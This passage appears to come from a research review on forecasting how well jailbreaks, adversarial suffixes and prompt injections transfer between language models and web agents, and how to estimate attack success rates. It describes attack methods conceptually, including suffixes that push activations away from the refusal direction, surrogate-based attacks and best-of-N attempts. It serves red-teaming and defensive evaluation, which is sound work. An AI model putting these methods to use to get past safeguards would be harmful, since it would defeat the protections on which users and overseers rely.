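Randomness in training may limit any prediction of this kind, as it did in Katzir and Elovici's study of a hundred digit classifiers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines this with 150 small models, six for each of 25 data recipes. It also compares each model's vulnerability to each prompt with that of Ai2's released model, OLMo 2 1B.

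After correction for measurement noise, the correlations with the released model averaged 0.636 and ranged from 0.443 to 0.704. Squaring the average gives about 40%, so most of the variation in which prompts worked was not shared. Noise would probably explain little of this difference even without the correction, since the reliability of each model's measurements was about 0.95. The released model is an outside comparison rather than an exact match, so a surrogate trained in the same way as its target could have a correlation above 0.636.

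Average vulnerability varied much less. Five of the models had mean scores between 0.469 and 0.512 on adversarial versions of harmful requests. A tester with a closely related surrogate might therefore estimate the average well and still choose the wrong prompts.

The paper's "transfer ratio" is a sound way to measure the second problem. The paper splits each model's replies into two halves and uses the first half to find the tenth of prompts on which model A is most vulnerable. The ratio is model B's mean vulnerability on those prompts divided by A's mean on the same prompts in the second half. If A's mean is 0.90 and B's is 0.72, the ratio is 0.8. Calculating A's mean from the first half would inflate it, as in the example of the 20 equal settings, and make transfer look worse than it is.

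### Refusal and the model's activations

Angell and colleagues compare whole models, but in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) look for features of single prompts. They study suffixes, short strings of apparent nonsense that an optimiser finds and the attacker adds to the end of a request. They test four small or older models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B.

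Ball and colleagues published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. It uses 10,000 suffixes for each model, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Trying each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for gives 990,000 results per model, all on transfer between requests within the same model.

How similar two requests are in meaning explains little about whether a suffix made for one will work on the other. The original version found only small effects. In the revised analysis, adding this similarity to the other features changed the share of variation explained by less than two percentage points on every model.

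The other features depend on the "refusal direction", which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Earlier research had found that adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes refusals of harmful ones less likely. Ball and colleagues measure three things:

- Refusal connectivity is how far the activations for the plain request already lie along the refusal direction.
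- Suffix push is how far the suffix moves them back along that direction, away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves them in all other directions.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two, with a horizontal refusal direction one unit long. If a plain request has activations (5, 2) and the suffix moves them to (2, 6), then connectivity is 5, suffix push is 3 and orthogonal shift is 4.

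The revised analysis predicts success from these features with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which also includes a separate adjustment for each request and each suffix. It reports both the marginal R², which is the share of variation that the features explain, and the conditional R², which is the share that the features and adjustments explain together.

| Suffixes made on | Tried on | Marginal R² | Conditional R² |
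|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 | Qwen2.5 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

Suffix push is the most dependable feature. A larger push was associated with more jailbreak success on all four models and in transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. Orthogonal shift is less consistent. In the revised regressions, a larger shift was associated with more success on Qwen and Llama 3.2 but less on Vicuna and Llama 2.

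The last row of the table is closer to a missing result than to a clear failure of the features. The 2025 version attributes the lack of significant effects in this direction to the very low number of successes. Successes are also very rare in the revised regression, whose intercept implies that a typical suffix has less than a one in ten billion chance of working on a typical request. With so few successes, the regression can fit the results almost perfectly just from which requests and suffixes were involved, which explains the conditional R² of 0.98. The two rows for transfer between models also use only 9,900 results each, a hundredth of the number in the other rows.

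R² falls from 0.69 for transfer within Qwen to 0.35 for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but even this drop depends on the method. The 2025 version used a simpler regression and a different kind of R², and the features predicted transfer about as well between the two models (0.27) as within Qwen (0.28). All four figures are for models that the regression had already seen.

### Whose activations, and who can read them

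Ball and colleagues don't state which model supplied the activations for the two rows on transfer between models, but their results suggest it was the target model. They note that the pattern from Llama 3.2 to Qwen mirrors the one within Qwen. The coefficients for refusal connectivity are also close, at −1.26 from Llama 3.2 to Qwen and −1.29 within Qwen, compared with only −0.18 within Llama 3.2.

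A tester could use the features to predict transfer to a closed model only if the activations come from the surrogate. In that case, an R² of 0.35 would be a promising result for a method that uses only local models. If the activations come from the target, the features are only a diagnostic measure. Fitting the regression once with each model's activations would settle the matter.

Angell and colleagues' similarity measure is also diagnostic, so although a tester can compute any prompt's strength on the surrogate, they can't check whether the hidden target is similar enough for that strength to be informative about the target. Helm and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models' answers, but they predict a model's overall susceptibility, not the success of individual prompts.

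Both groups also deliberately changed the similarity of two models or the features of a prompt, and attack success generally moved in the expected direction, at least for modest changes. The correlations are therefore less likely to be coincidental, but the measures are no easier to obtain.

*One Leak Away* (2025) describes a design that a tester can use for one kind of target, a private model that a company has fine-tuned from a public one. The tester fine-tunes several local copies of the public model and records which prompts work on them. The tester then trains a probe, a simple classifier, on the results from all the copies except one. The probe predicts whether a prompt will work from the public model's activations alone, and the tester checks its predictions on the copy left out.

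This design rightly takes activation features only from local models and tests them on a held-out local model. The result extends to the company's model only if the company's fine-tuning resembles the tester's. Testing on the held-out model can't reveal a safeguard that the company added and the tester didn't anticipate.

### Why transfer depends on direction

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. This suggests but does not establish that a more robust surrogate produces better attacks. The clearest data on this question come from web agents, language models that operate a browser for a user.

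*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six web agents on copies of popular websites. Each page contained a prompt injection, an instruction planted in the page's text to divert the agent from its task. Pairing 18 tasks with 35 injections gave 630 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the planted element, so successes could be counted without a judge.

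GPT-5 was the most resistant model, with 80 successful attacks (13%), and DeepSeek-R1 was the least, with 273 (43%). Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks that succeed on more robust models transfer better, and that an attacker can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

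The counts behind one pair of models show how much of this is arithmetic.

| | GPT-5's successes, tried on DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1's successes, tried on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Injections that worked on the first model | 80 | 273 |
| Of those, worked on the second | 71 | 71 |
| Transfer rate | 89% | 26% |
| Share of the second model's successes found | 26% | 89% |

The same 71 cases produce both transfer rates, and only the number they are divided by changes. For any fixed set of attacks:

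(transfer from A to B) / (transfer from B to A) = (ASR of B) / (ASR of A)

Here both sides are about 3.4. Transfer from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 could not have exceeded 80/273, or 29%, because GPT-5 failed only 80 times. The observed 26% is close to that limit, so calling it poor transfer is misleading.

Correlation, which is the same in both directions, gives a better idea than transfer rates of how much two models have in common. The correlation between attack success on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-R1, calculated from the published figures, is 0.35. Between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 it is 0.66, so GPT-5's failures predict Claude's much better than they predict DeepSeek-R1's, even though the transfer rates from GPT-5 to the two models are almost the same (90% and 89%).

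The better surrogate depends on the tester's goal. The attacks that succeed on GPT-5 form a short list that mostly works on DeepSeek-R1, which suits someone with few attempts. But a defender who tested DeepSeek-R1 with that list alone would miss 202 of the 273 attacks that work on it. The attacks that succeed on DeepSeek-R1 form a longer list that mostly fails on GPT-5 but includes nearly every attack that works there.

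A low attack success rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is robust. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of the tasks without an attack, compared with 83% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Attacks on Llama succeeded 17% of the time, perhaps partly because it often failed to make progress on the tasks. The attacks that did succeed still transferred to other models at an average rate of 70%, slightly above the 69% for Claude. Transfer rates seem to be higher for models on which attacks rarely succeed, whatever the reason.

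Some of the agreement between models may come from the test cases. Each TRAP task used one of two kinds of clickable element, and one kind accounted for 77 of the 80 successful attacks on GPT-5 and 77.5% of successful attacks overall. Two models can therefore appear to share a weakness because both react to the same easy cases. A predictor based on another model's result should have to beat one based only on the kind of element in the case.

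The formula above doesn't apply when someone optimises attacks separately on each surrogate, as Ball and colleagues did, because the two directions then use different attacks. But the same influence is present. Qwen was easier to jailbreak than Llama 3.2, so we would expect attacks transferred to Qwen to succeed more often than those transferred to Llama 3.2, even if the two surrogates produced equally good suffixes.

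### Attacks that work only where they were made

An attack may fail to transfer because it disguises a request from one model but not from others. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* argues that added text can draw the surrogate's attention away from the words that reveal a harmful purpose. The target may still detect those words and refuse. In that case, the strong result on the surrogate reflects overfitting to how that model processes prompts.

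*JailBound* (2026) offers some evidence that, as with images, the best local result does not always give the best target result. It compared two ways of selecting prompts optimised on Qwen2.5-14B. The one that favoured the most aggressive local optima transferred less well to every target in the main comparison. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it succeeded 34.1% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the other. The paper suggests overfitting as a possible reason.

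A target's size can also be a poor predictor of the same attack's success. Averaged over the two versions, the attack succeeded 50% of the time on a Llama model with one billion parameters, 26% on one with three billion, 41% on one with eight billion and 24% on one with eleven billion. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the models' training from that of any safeguards around them.

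Transfer failed most thoroughly between vision-language models, which accept an image along with text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised images to make such models comply with harmful requests and tested the images on more than 40 open models. The images always worked on the model they were optimised for but transferred little or not at all to any other, even when the two models shared a vision component or a language model.

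Using several surrogates did not improve transfer either. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on three groups of eight models, and each image worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it. The local loss for a group settled at the same value as for a single model, and running the optimisation for much longer made no difference. Both local signals were as good as they could be while transfer was close to zero.

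Schaeffer and colleagues then tried targets that were near-copies of the attacked model. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the replies were.

| Target | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model | Not separately stated | About 87.5% |
| Same starting point, extra training data | About 15% | 40–60% |
| The attacked model after three passes through the data instead of one | About 30% | About 40% |
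| Same starting point, training split into two stages | Not separately stated | No transfer |

Schaeffer and colleagues achieved strong transfer only when they attacked eight models very similar to the target, and even this failed on the model trained in two stages. That model had the same components and starting point as the others, so a tester who judged similarity by ancestry would have expected success. Schaeffer and colleagues admit they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". Angell and colleagues' neighbour measure might supply one, but somebody would have to test it on these models.

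The paper acknowledges that transferable image jailbreaks may exist, and *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports images made on an open model that also bypass the safeguards of a closed one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the claim holds up, the 2024 result reflects the limits of the attacks available then, not a permanent strength of vision-language models.

### Small models as an early warning

A defender can use transfer in the opposite direction, from large models to small ones. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) test whether a tiny model's replies can reveal an attack meant for a large one. They made 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three models, including a Llama and a Qwen with at least 70 billion parameters, and ran them on six "draft" models with 125 million to one billion parameters.

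Jailbreak transfer rates varied considerably. But across 20 replies to each prompt, ordinary questions almost never produced an unsafe reply, while many of the jailbreak prompts produced at least a few. The safeguard therefore collects several draft replies, checks them with an existing safety classifier, and blocks the prompt from reaching the large model if too many are unsafe.

In the main evaluation, the safeguard blocked a prompt if at least four of 20 drafts (more than 15%) were unsafe. Suppose each draft has a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one unsafe draft is 88%, but the chance of four or more is only 13%. A lower threshold would catch more of these attacks but cause more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of drafts for harmless prompts, a threshold of one would block 18% of those prompts, while a threshold of four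 would block almost none.

Cai and colleagues compare the safeguard with LlamaGuard 2, a safety classifier. Compared with LlamaGuard 2 reading only the prompt, the better draft model cut the rate of missed attacks by 57% for optimised suffixes and about 8% for AutoDAN, another automated method, for an average of 32.4%. Compared with LlamaGuard 2 waiting for the large model's reply, the average reduction was 17.4%, and the safeguard's detection on the 70-billion-parameter Llama took 97% less time.

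All three approaches answered at least 98% of the harmless prompts correctly. But those prompts came from a general problem-solving test, so this result doesn't show how the safeguard treats legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, where false alarms are more likely.

These results are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. The safeguard also treats a draft model's refusal as a warning sign, so it can flag a prompt even when no jailbreak succeeds. And a tiny model with little safety training may answer a harmful request with or without a jailbreak. The results lack a comparison with plain harmful requests. If those produced just as many unsafe drafts, the draft model would be detecting the subject of the request rather than predicting that the jailbreak would work on the large model.

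That may not matter to a defender. Blocking a harmful prompt that the large model would have refused anyway does almost no harm, so the safeguard only has to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A tester has the harder task of predicting which harmful prompts will jailbreak the model.

The defender has to worry about attackers who adapt. Cai and colleagues argue that vocabulary differences between the draft and target models make it hard to write a prompt that fools the large target model without the small draft model flagging it. The failures described above give some reason to doubt this, since prompts and images often work on one model and not on another even when nobody is trying to produce that result.

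## Forecasting a target's overall success rate

A defender deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often attacks on it succeed. Most of the measures described so far rank prompts, surrogates or settings instead, and a ranking can be accurate without giving the success rate. Helm and colleagues used two judges that ranked 79 language models in nearly the same order, but the average attack success rate was 51% with the refusal-phrase judge and 23% with the language-model judge.

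### What a forecast has to state

A forecast such as "20% of attacks will succeed" means little unless it specifies the target, attack family, budget, judge and interval. The target includes its configuration, such as its system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages). Helm and colleagues gave one small model, Gemma 3 4B, 100 different system prompts, and its attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%.

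The budget can also change which attack does better. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues on the Vicuna model, an attack that rewrites the request led one that sets it in a fictional story by 32 percentage points. When both attacks could collect at most five replies per request, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the rewriting attack's parallel searches from five to one, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal.

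A complete forecast might therefore read: "Using this attack family, with one attempt per request, this judge will count between 11% and 33% of attempts on this version of the model as successes." Someone can check that forecast later, which isn't possible with a bare percentage.

### A small pilot on the target

The simplest way to forecast the rate is to try a random sample of attacks on the target. If 10 of 50 succeed, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. The ends of the interval are the two values of p that solve this equation, where p̂ is the observed rate, N is the number of queries and z is 1.96:

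(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p) / N

*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses this interval for attack success rates. The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), gives a similar 9% to 31% here but is unreliable when successes are rare. If none of the 50 attacks succeeds, it gives 0% to 0%, while the equation above gives 0% to 7%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem because they assume many independent observations, which language-model evaluations rarely have. The paper finds that bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the data, also perform poorly, and it recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited classical ones.

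A larger pilot narrows the interval slowly:

| Queries | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 11% to 33% |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% |
| 500 | 100 | 17% to 24% |

These intervals assume that the attempts are independent. If the 50 queries are five replies to each of ten requests, and results for the same request correlate at 0.5, they carry about as much information as 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17, independent queries. The interval then widens to roughly 7% to 44%. A tester who wants to forecast the rate over many requests should therefore spread a small pilot across as many different requests as possible.

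When requests get unequal numbers of attempts, the success rate over all attempts can differ greatly from the average of the requests' own rates. If one request gets 40 attempts and 30 succeed, while nine others get one failed attempt each, the rate over all attempts is 30/49, or 61%, but the average of the ten requests' rates is 7.5%. *Cortex* keeps these two figures separate, and forecasters need to specify which one they are predicting.

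### What a local measure adds to the pilot

A pilot may happen to contain too many easy attacks. If a tester has a local measure of how easy each attack is, they can correct for this with a standard statistical method called control variates:

corrected rate = pilot ASR − b × (average of the local measure in the pilot − its average over all the attacks)

Here b is the slope of the line that best predicts target success from the local measure. Suppose a tester has 10,000 attacks, 30% of which work on a held-out local model. A random pilot of 50 attacks includes 20 (40%) that work on that model. Fourteen of those 20 succeed on the target, compared with 3 of the other 30. The pilot ASR is 17/50, or 34%, and b is 0.70 − 0.10, or 0.60. The corrected rate is 34% − 0.60 × (40% − 30%), or 28%.

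If the local measure correlates with target success at r, and the tester knows its average over all the attacks, the correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r². *FAB-PPI* (2025) gives this as a textbook result, and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) applies it to testing models. A pilot of n queries is then worth n / (1 − r²) ordinary ones:

| Correlation with target success | What 50 queries are worth | How much narrower the interval becomes |
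|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 52 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 67 | 13% |
| 0.60 | 78 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 98 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 263 | 56% |

The first row uses the correlation from the invented table of 1,000 examples, where knowing the local results was equivalent to just two extra queries. In the web-agent tests described earlier, already having the GPT-5 results could make 50 queries as informative as up to about 89 on Claude Sonnet 3.7 (r = 0.66), but only 57 on DeepSeek-R1 (r = 0.35).

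A local measure can improve the forecast even if its level is wrong, such as a local ASR that is 50 points too high. *The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026), which uses the same method to estimate demand, points out that correlation matters more than accuracy because subtracting the average removes a constant bias. But the correction does nothing if the attack succeeds locally on every input, so a score from held-out models is better than success on the surrogate.

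In practice, the tester has to estimate the local average. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, study a similar problem, in which cheap simulations help to estimate how a self-driving car or a four-legged robot performs in the real world. With n paired tests and k extra runs of the cheap measure alone, the variance factor becomes:

1 − r² × k / (k + n)

At r = 0.6, 50 target queries with 50 extra local runs give the same precision as 61 target queries alone. With 500 extra local runs, they give the same precision as 74, close to the limit of 78. If 50 target queries alone would be precise enough, 34 with 500 extra local runs would give about the same precision.

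A tester could combine several local measures into one score. *A Control Variate Approach for Improving Efficiency of Ensemble Monte Carlo* (2008) gives the general result, with r² replaced by the share of variance that all the measures explain together. But learning how to combine them takes data. Luo and colleagues set aside some of the paired tests for this, which leaves fewer for the estimate. If a tester used half of 50 queries to learn the score, the correlation would have to rise from 0.60 to above 0.82 to keep the estimate as precise. The tester could keep all 50 queries for the estimate by learning the score on a local model used in place of the target.

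A small pilot gives an uncertain estimate of r. An observed correlation of 0.6 from 50 queries is compatible with a true value of roughly 0.39 to 0.75, so the 50 queries might be worth anywhere from 59 to 115. Estimating b from the same queries also adds a small bias that shrinks quickly as the pilot grows. The pilot must be a random sample of the attacks, not just the most promising ones. At moderate correlations, sending 30 more queries may work just as well if the tester can easily do so.

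### Using models that someone has already tested

Instead of studying attacks one at a time, a tester can compare the target with other models whose rates are known. Helm and colleagues do this using only the models' replies:

1. Send the same prompts to every model.
2. Use a separate text-embedding model to turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. Calculate the distance between every two models from the differences between their replies.
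4. Place the models on an eight-dimensional map that preserves these distances as well as possible.
5. Predict the new model's ASR from its position and the known ASRs of the other models.

For the third step, they square the distance between the two models' replies to each prompt, average the squares and take the square root. If the two models' replies are 3 units apart on one prompt and 4 on another, the distance between the models is √((9 + 16) / 2), or about 3.5. Helm and colleagues call the resulting arrangement a "behavioural geometry".

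They tested it on 79 models, including small open models and large closed ones. In each of 200 random splits, they treated 50 models as already tested and predicted the ASR of the other 29 on 2,622 fixed prompts, using between 1 and 100 replies from each of those 29.

The best way to use the map was to combine its prediction with the success rate in the new model's own replies. With five queries, a plain sample can only produce estimates such as 0%, 20% or 40%, so the map has a lot to add. With 50, it has almost nothing left to add:

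| Queries to the new model | Reduction in average error from adding the map to a plain sample |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 0.3 points |

These figures use the refusal-phrase judge. The gains were similar with four other embedding models. The combined forecast gave the plain sample 17% of the weight after one query and 84% after 50.

Other baselines were stronger. By five queries, the combined method did better than predicting the average ASR of the tested models, or the average for models from the same provider. The Rasch model, a method from educational testing that accounts for how difficult each prompt was for earlier models, was a stronger baseline than these averages and did better than the map alone from ten queries onwards. Combining all three methods worked best, with an average error of 10.8 points at five queries, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model.

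With an error of that size, the forecast isn't precise, but it could help someone decide which models to test first. For finding the most vulnerable quarter of models, the combined forecast scored 0.84 with ten queries and 0.94 with 50, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.25 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Helm and colleagues correctly say that the 50-query forecast needs about 98% fewer prompts than the full evaluation, but most of that reduction comes from sampling, since a plain sample of 50 does nearly as well.

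The map may be more useful when attacks on the target are risky or forbidden. Maps built from harmless prompts predicted ASR about as well as maps built from a typical category of harmful prompts, so a tester could make a rough forecast without attacking the target.

The forecast still depends on the new model resembling those already tested. A new kind of safeguard could lower the model's ASR without changing its answers to harmless questions. A tester could use the errors on left-out models to build a prediction interval for a particular model, which the average error doesn't provide, but the interval would be reliable only for models similar to those tested. The 2,622 prompts were fixed, so the forecast doesn't cover an attacker who keeps adapting to the target.

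### Cheap tests in place of costly attacks

Strong attacks on language models can take so much computation that even testers with full access want a faster method. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether three methods that need little computation could predict the result of a computationally intensive suite of six attacks. The suite tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any prompt worked. They ran it on 33 open models with under ten billion parameters, making more than seven million attempts in total.

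| Cheap test | What it does | Access needed | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the harmful request unchanged | The model's answers | About 1 second |
| Prefilling | Starts the model's reply for it | A service that allows this | About 1 second |
| Embedding-space attack | Changes the numbers that represent the input text inside the model | The model's weights | About 5 seconds |

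The full suite took 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end graphics card, or about six days for all 300.

Of the three tests, direct prompting came closest to the suite's ranking of the models. Across model families, its ASR had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the suite's, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two. This is encouraging for black-box testing because direct prompting needs only the target's answers.

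Direct prompting was much worse at predicting the level of the suite's ASR. It usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the suite broke almost every time. A model with a direct ASR of 1% might therefore have a far higher suite ASR than a model at 0%, and no straight line fits the relation well. Embedding-space attacks gave a better linear fit, and the highest Pearson correlation that Beyer and colleagues report is 0.87. But these attacks require the model's weights, so they can't be run on a hidden target.

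Low direct ASRs also make the ranking unreliable when there are few requests. A model that answers 2% of harmful requests has a 36% chance of answering none out of 50, which would make it indistinguishable from a model that never answers them. With 300 requests, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Beyer and colleagues found that direct prompting gave the best ranking only with 50 requests or more, and they expect this minimum to rise as models become more robust.

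Many of the 33 models were variants of the same few base models, so they provide less evidence than 33 unrelated ones would. Beyer and colleagues say their results need checking on larger models and other attacks. To forecast the suite's success rate against a hidden model from its direct ASR, a tester would also need to fit the relation between the two rates, using several similar models on which someone had already run the compute-intensive suite.

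### Forecasting many attempts from a few

The earlier formula for repeated replies gives a simple forecast of the result of N attempts per request. The tester estimates each request's success rate p from a few attempts, calculates 1 − (1 − p)^N, and averages the results over all requests.

This forecast is too low when some requests rarely succeed. For example, an attack with a 0.5% success rate has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The tester would then estimate its success rate as zero and forecast no successes for any number of further attempts. But the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is over 99%.

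To avoid this, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how success rates vary across all the requests. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, this gives:

ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

C is a constant that depends on α and β. If the tester has already measured the ASR after n attempts, they can forecast the ASR after N attempts without calculating C:

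forecast = 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

Suppose the ASR is 70% after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.30 × 0.1^0.3, or about 85%. If α were 0.5, the forecast would be about 91%. A larger α therefore means the failure rate falls faster with more attempts, although the paper's discussion of required budgets states the opposite.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula well outside the fitted range. They used 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. Forecasts of the ASR after 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, had an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method.

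Half of the 12 true rates were above 97%, which left little room for a forecast to be too high. But the new method also worked in harder cases. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, it predicted 74.3% and the simple method predicted 63.4%, while the true rate was 75.2%. The new method's largest error was about 6 points, with a forecast of 82.5% and a true rate of 88.6%. Nine of its 12 forecasts were too low, so a defender should probably treat them as slightly optimistic.

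The number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. On GPT-4.1-mini, small random changes to the text at first succeeded less often than adversarial suffixes written by a model trained for the task. The random changes overtook the suffixes within 15 attempts, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes.

This accuracy takes 15,900 queries to the target, with 100 attempts on each of 159 requests. Smaller forecasts can use fewer queries. For one combination of attack, model and judge, a forecast from ten attempts per request put the ASR after 50 attempts at 93.1%, compared with a true rate of 93.3%. Even that took 1,590 queries. Using fewer requests also reduces the number of queries, and fitting the distribution to 40 requests instead of 159 raised the main forecast's average error only from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

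Feng and colleagues warn that α depends on the particular attack, target, judge and set of requests, so an estimate from a local model may not hold for the target. Their experiments always estimate α on the target itself. The interval they calculate reflects the uncertainty in α but treats the measured ASR after n attempts as exact, so it is too narrow for a forecast about new requests.

The formula could also fail well beyond 1,000 attempts. Its forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase, so it will end up too high if the target never gives a harmful answer to some requests. The "true" rates in the test were based on judges' verdicts, which may include some false successes.

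### Forecasting from the number of surrogates

Attackers can also improve transfer by using more surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, drew groups of 1 to 64 image classifiers from a pool of 64, made targeted attacks on 100 images and tested them on seven other classifiers. They fitted the results with:

ASR = a × log T + c

T is the number of surrogates, so each doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points to the predicted ASR. The reported average squared errors for this formula are 0.0023 to 0.0040, on a scale where an ASR of 100% is 1. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5 to 6 percentage points, which are small enough to show a trend but too large for a precise forecast.

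Those errors also come from the data used to fit the formula, so they don't show how well it predicts the ASR for larger groups of surrogates. The formula must eventually fail because it has no upper limit, while ASR can't exceed 100%. If one surrogate gives an ASR of 20% and each doubling adds 10 points, 64 surrogates give 80%, but 512 would give 110%. In untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to allow only a tiny change to the image to keep the ASR from quickly reaching 100%. An earlier paper, *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), also found that success rose as the number of surrogates increased from 4 to 20, but with 20 its attack almost always succeeded within 50 queries to the target, so adding more could improve it very little.

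The formula doesn't fit every attack either. A common momentum attack improved with more surrogates but fell below the straight line. Liu and colleagues found that the surrogates' gradients increasingly cancelled each other out, and that the trend held only for attacks designed to reduce this cancellation. This may help explain why Maho and colleagues gained almost nothing from adding random surrogates beyond the fifth.

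Even for a suitable attack, the tester doesn't know a hidden target's values of a and c. Liu and colleagues report that a depends on the target's architecture, while c changes with the attack's settings, the model and the class the attacker wants. For example, with 12 surrogates and the larger of two limits on how much the image could change, their attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 99% of the time when they wanted it to describe a cat, but only 52% of the time when they wanted a car.

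A tester could estimate both values by attacking the target with small groups of surrogates, but results from small groups vary a lot depending on which models they contain. Researchers could test such a forecast by fitting the line to groups of up to 16 surrogates and checking its predictions of the ASR for 32 and 64. They would also need to compare it with a simpler method, which is to use the same number of queries on attacks from the largest group and measure the ASR directly.
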